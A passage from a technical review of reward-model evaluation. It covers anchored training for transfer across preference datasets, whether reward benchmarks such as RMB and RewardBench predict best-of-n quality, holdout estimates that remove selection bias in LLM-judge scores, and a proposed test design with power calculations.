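where the features come from the last layer and only the answer's tokens count. The weight λ is small, at 0.0001. Larger weights held the student too close to the pretrained model and gave worse results. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time and nothing afterwards.

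Anchoring raised the Llama student's transfer gain from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 to 8.19 points. On the same transfer with Qwen3, the anchored student scored 2.61 points below its teacher, while the naive student roughly matched the teacher. Changing the anchoring strength or the layer did not fix this. When the Llama student was trained on Anthropic Helpful and tested on HelpSteer3, anchoring lowered the transfer gain from 4.59 to 2.08 points.

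In the paper's full table of accuracies, anchoring did worse than naive training in seven of the 24 transfers, although several figures in that table differ slightly from the main results. The error bars are also hard to trust. Each is a standard deviation over three training runs, but 0.72 and 0.77 appear dozens of times, which real variation would be unlikely to produce.

Le and colleagues also tested whether better accuracy on pairs led to better choices. The Llama reward models picked the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts:

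| Source dataset | Best of four, naive | Best of four, anchored | Pairs, naive | Pairs, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.2% | 48.9% | 69.6% | 72.1% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 44.2% | 45.2% | 70.3% | 70.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 53.6% | 55.5% | 76.4% | 77.4% |

Anchoring raised accuracy in choosing the best of four answers by 2.2 points on average, but the table has no error bars. If the test used about as many prompts as UltraFeedback's 1,728 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The gain from training on HelpSteer3 would then probably be real, while the gain from training on Anthropic Helpful could be chance. Training on UltraFeedback itself raised accuracy by eight or nine points over training on another dataset, far more than anchoring did. The test counts the answer GPT-4 rated highest as the best, so the gain from anchoring could be a closer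 match to GPT-4's preferences.

Anchoring does not use an uncertainty estimate, but the protocol would suit studies of methods that do. Yang and colleagues' Laplace penalty and Coste and colleagues' ensembles both improved best-of-n results, but each study measured the improvement with a single gold reward model. Repeating those experiments with proxy reward models trained on one dataset and gold rewards from another would show whether the improvement transfers.

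### How well reward benchmarks predict best-of-n quality

Most developers compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed benchmark. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models that rank higher on such a benchmark lead to better answers in use. Its own benchmark has more than 18,000 preference pairs from 49 kinds of situation, with answers from 14 language models. It also has lists in which the reward model must score one good answer above every worse one. The lists are harder than the pairs. On helpfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 84% of pairs correctly and 71% of lists, which is about the rate expected for getting two independent pairs right.

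Each reward model then chose the best of five answers to prompts from other benchmarks: Arena-Hard, a safety test, and MixEval, which has known correct answers. Zhou and colleagues ranked the reward models by the quality of their choices and compared this ranking with those from RMB and RewardBench. The rank correlation was poor for RewardBench but positive for RMB, where it was generally higher for lists than for pairs.

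This is useful evidence against relying on RewardBench, but the sample of reward models was small. The test used models that output a numerical score, and RMB's leaderboard has eight of them. With a sample that size, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Five answers per prompt is also too few to cause much overoptimization, so a reward model that ranks well here might still fail at n = 512.

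GPT-4 provided RMB's labels, which matched human judgments on 75% of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs. Arena-Hard also uses GPT-4 as a judge, so part of the correlation between the two benchmarks may come from GPT-4's preferences. The MixEval results mostly avoid this problem.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to use uncertainty to improve the benchmark. They had two language models with about 70 billion parameters vote repeatedly on each pair and gave more weight to pairs where the votes agreed. This weighting did not make the benchmark better at predicting best-of-five quality. They suspect that it favoured easy pairs, which do little to separate good reward models from bad ones.

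Newer results also show that pair accuracy is an imperfect guide. In Le and colleagues' test, the naive reward model trained on Anthropic Helpful was slightly more accurate on pairs than the one trained on HelpSteer3, but slightly worse at picking the best of four responses. The match between reward model and language model also matters for reinforcement learning. Fein and colleagues cite work by the RewardBench 2 team in which training went better when both came from the same base model. A fixed benchmark gives each reward model one score, regardless of which language model it will be used to train.

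### Scoring a winner with the score that chose it

Some gains come from how an experiment measures the selected answer. An LLM judge often gives the same answer different scores on different calls. If the system picks the answer with the highest score and the experiment reports that same score, the result tends to be too high, because the system favors answers whose scores were raised by chance. This is the selection effect from the normal example, with the error coming from random variation in the judge.

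Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, show how to remove this bias when several scores exist for every answer. Suppose a judge scores two answers three times each:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7.33 |
| Answer B | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.67 |

Reusing the scores would select A and report 7.33. The holdout method selects with two scores and evaluates with the remaining one:

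1. Scores 1 and 2 favour A, which gets 7 on score 3.
2. Scores 2 and 3 favour B, which gets 6 on score 1.
3. Scores 3 and 1 favour A, which gets 6 on score 2.

The estimate is the average of 7, 6 and 6, or 6.33. No evaluation uses a score that helped to choose the winner, so luck in the selection does not inflate the estimate. It can easily be too low or too high on a single prompt, but the errors average out over many prompts.

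The bias from reusing the selecting score can be large. In one simulation by Shah and Li, eight answers had true averages between 0.2 and 0.8, and single scores had a standard deviation of 0.6. With four scores per answer, reusing the selecting score gave a typical error of 0.85, which is more than the whole range of true averages. The holdout approach gave a typical error of 0.24.

One drawback of removing the bias is that the estimate then describes a slightly different system. With K scores per answer, it gives the expected result of selecting with K − 1 scores. Shah and Li prove that, without further assumptions about the judge, no method can use those K scores alone to give an unbiased estimate for selection with all K.

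The other drawback of the holdout method is a larger random error. Suppose two answers are equally good, the judge scores each 16 times, and single scores have a standard deviation of 1. The typical error on one prompt is 0.34 with the holdout method and 0.25 with reuse, so reuse is better on a single prompt. But reuse overestimates by 0.14 on average, and this does not shrink with more prompts. Over 100 such prompts, the typical error of the average is about 0.03 with the holdout method and still 0.14 with reuse.

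A solution that takes less compute is to score the winner once more and report only the new score. With 64 answers and one score each, this takes 65 scoring calls instead of 64, and it evaluates the system exactly as the developer would use it.

Neither approach corrects a mistake that the judge makes every time. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score on every run, so scoring it again adds no information. The guarantee also assumes that repeated scores are independent. In a simulation where single scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 and an answer's repeated scores had a correlation of 0.4, the holdout estimate was too high by 0.14. Ensembles have the same problem because their members share errors.

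### A test that could establish a general gain

A convincing test of an uncertainty penalty in best-of-n would apply several selection rules to the same fixed set of answers. Four language models from different developers, at least one of them newer than the reward model's preference data, would each write 64 answers to every prompt. The rules would be to select by a single reward model's score, that score with a length correction, the mean score of an ensemble, and that mean minus the uncertainty penalty. The comparison between the last two matters most, because averaging alone accounted for most of the benefit in earlier experiments.

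The rules should also use equal compute, so the single reward model should get as much as the ensemble, spent on either a larger model or more sampled answers. Methods that send uncertain pairs to a stronger judge should be compared with sending random pairs and with sending the pairs with the smallest reward differences, using the same number of judge calls in each case.

The developers would choose the penalty weight and the number of samples on prompts with familiar constraints, then keep both fixed and test on prompts with new types of constraints. IFBench has been public since July 2025, so newer language models may have been trained on its constraints. The test should therefore use a new set, kept private until the test is over. That set should include more than rules that apply to the whole answer. Goldstein and colleagues have released a pipeline that could supply some constraints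 on content and on particular sections of a document.

Code would check the requirements it can, and a judge model would check the rest. The judge should come from a developer with no part in the reward model or its preference labels. It should receive a checklist of the requirements and score each winning answer in a new call. People would compare a few hundred of the same answers without knowing which rule chose them. To control for length, each rule would choose once from all 64 answers and once from those within 10% of the median answer length for that prompt. Instructions that set a length would need a separate analysis because length is part of the request.

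The number of prompts determines how small a gain the test can detect. Suppose that on 20% of prompts, one of two rules meets all the constraints and the other doesn't. With 300 prompts, the difference between their pass rates has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a true gain must be about seven points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a two-point gain with the same probability takes about 3,900 prompts. This is feasible because MOSAIC, an existing benchmark described by Goldstein and colleagues, has 4,000 synthetic prompts.

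Shah and Li explain how to calculate the error bars. Each prompt counts as one observation, however many answers or judge calls it involves, and the interval comes from the differences between two rules on the same prompt. If the method trains a language model instead of choosing among answers, the whole training run also needs repeating, perhaps ten times per method.

The gain would count as general if its interval stayed above zero for each of the four language models on the new constraints, with the unrelated judge and at matched length, and if the answers did the main task no worse. A gain that appears only on the familiar constraints would suggest practice or tuning. If the gain disappears at matched length, the penalty mostly changed answer length. If a judge related to the preference labels scores the answers higher but people and the unrelated judge do not, the related judge and the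 labels probably share the same preferences.
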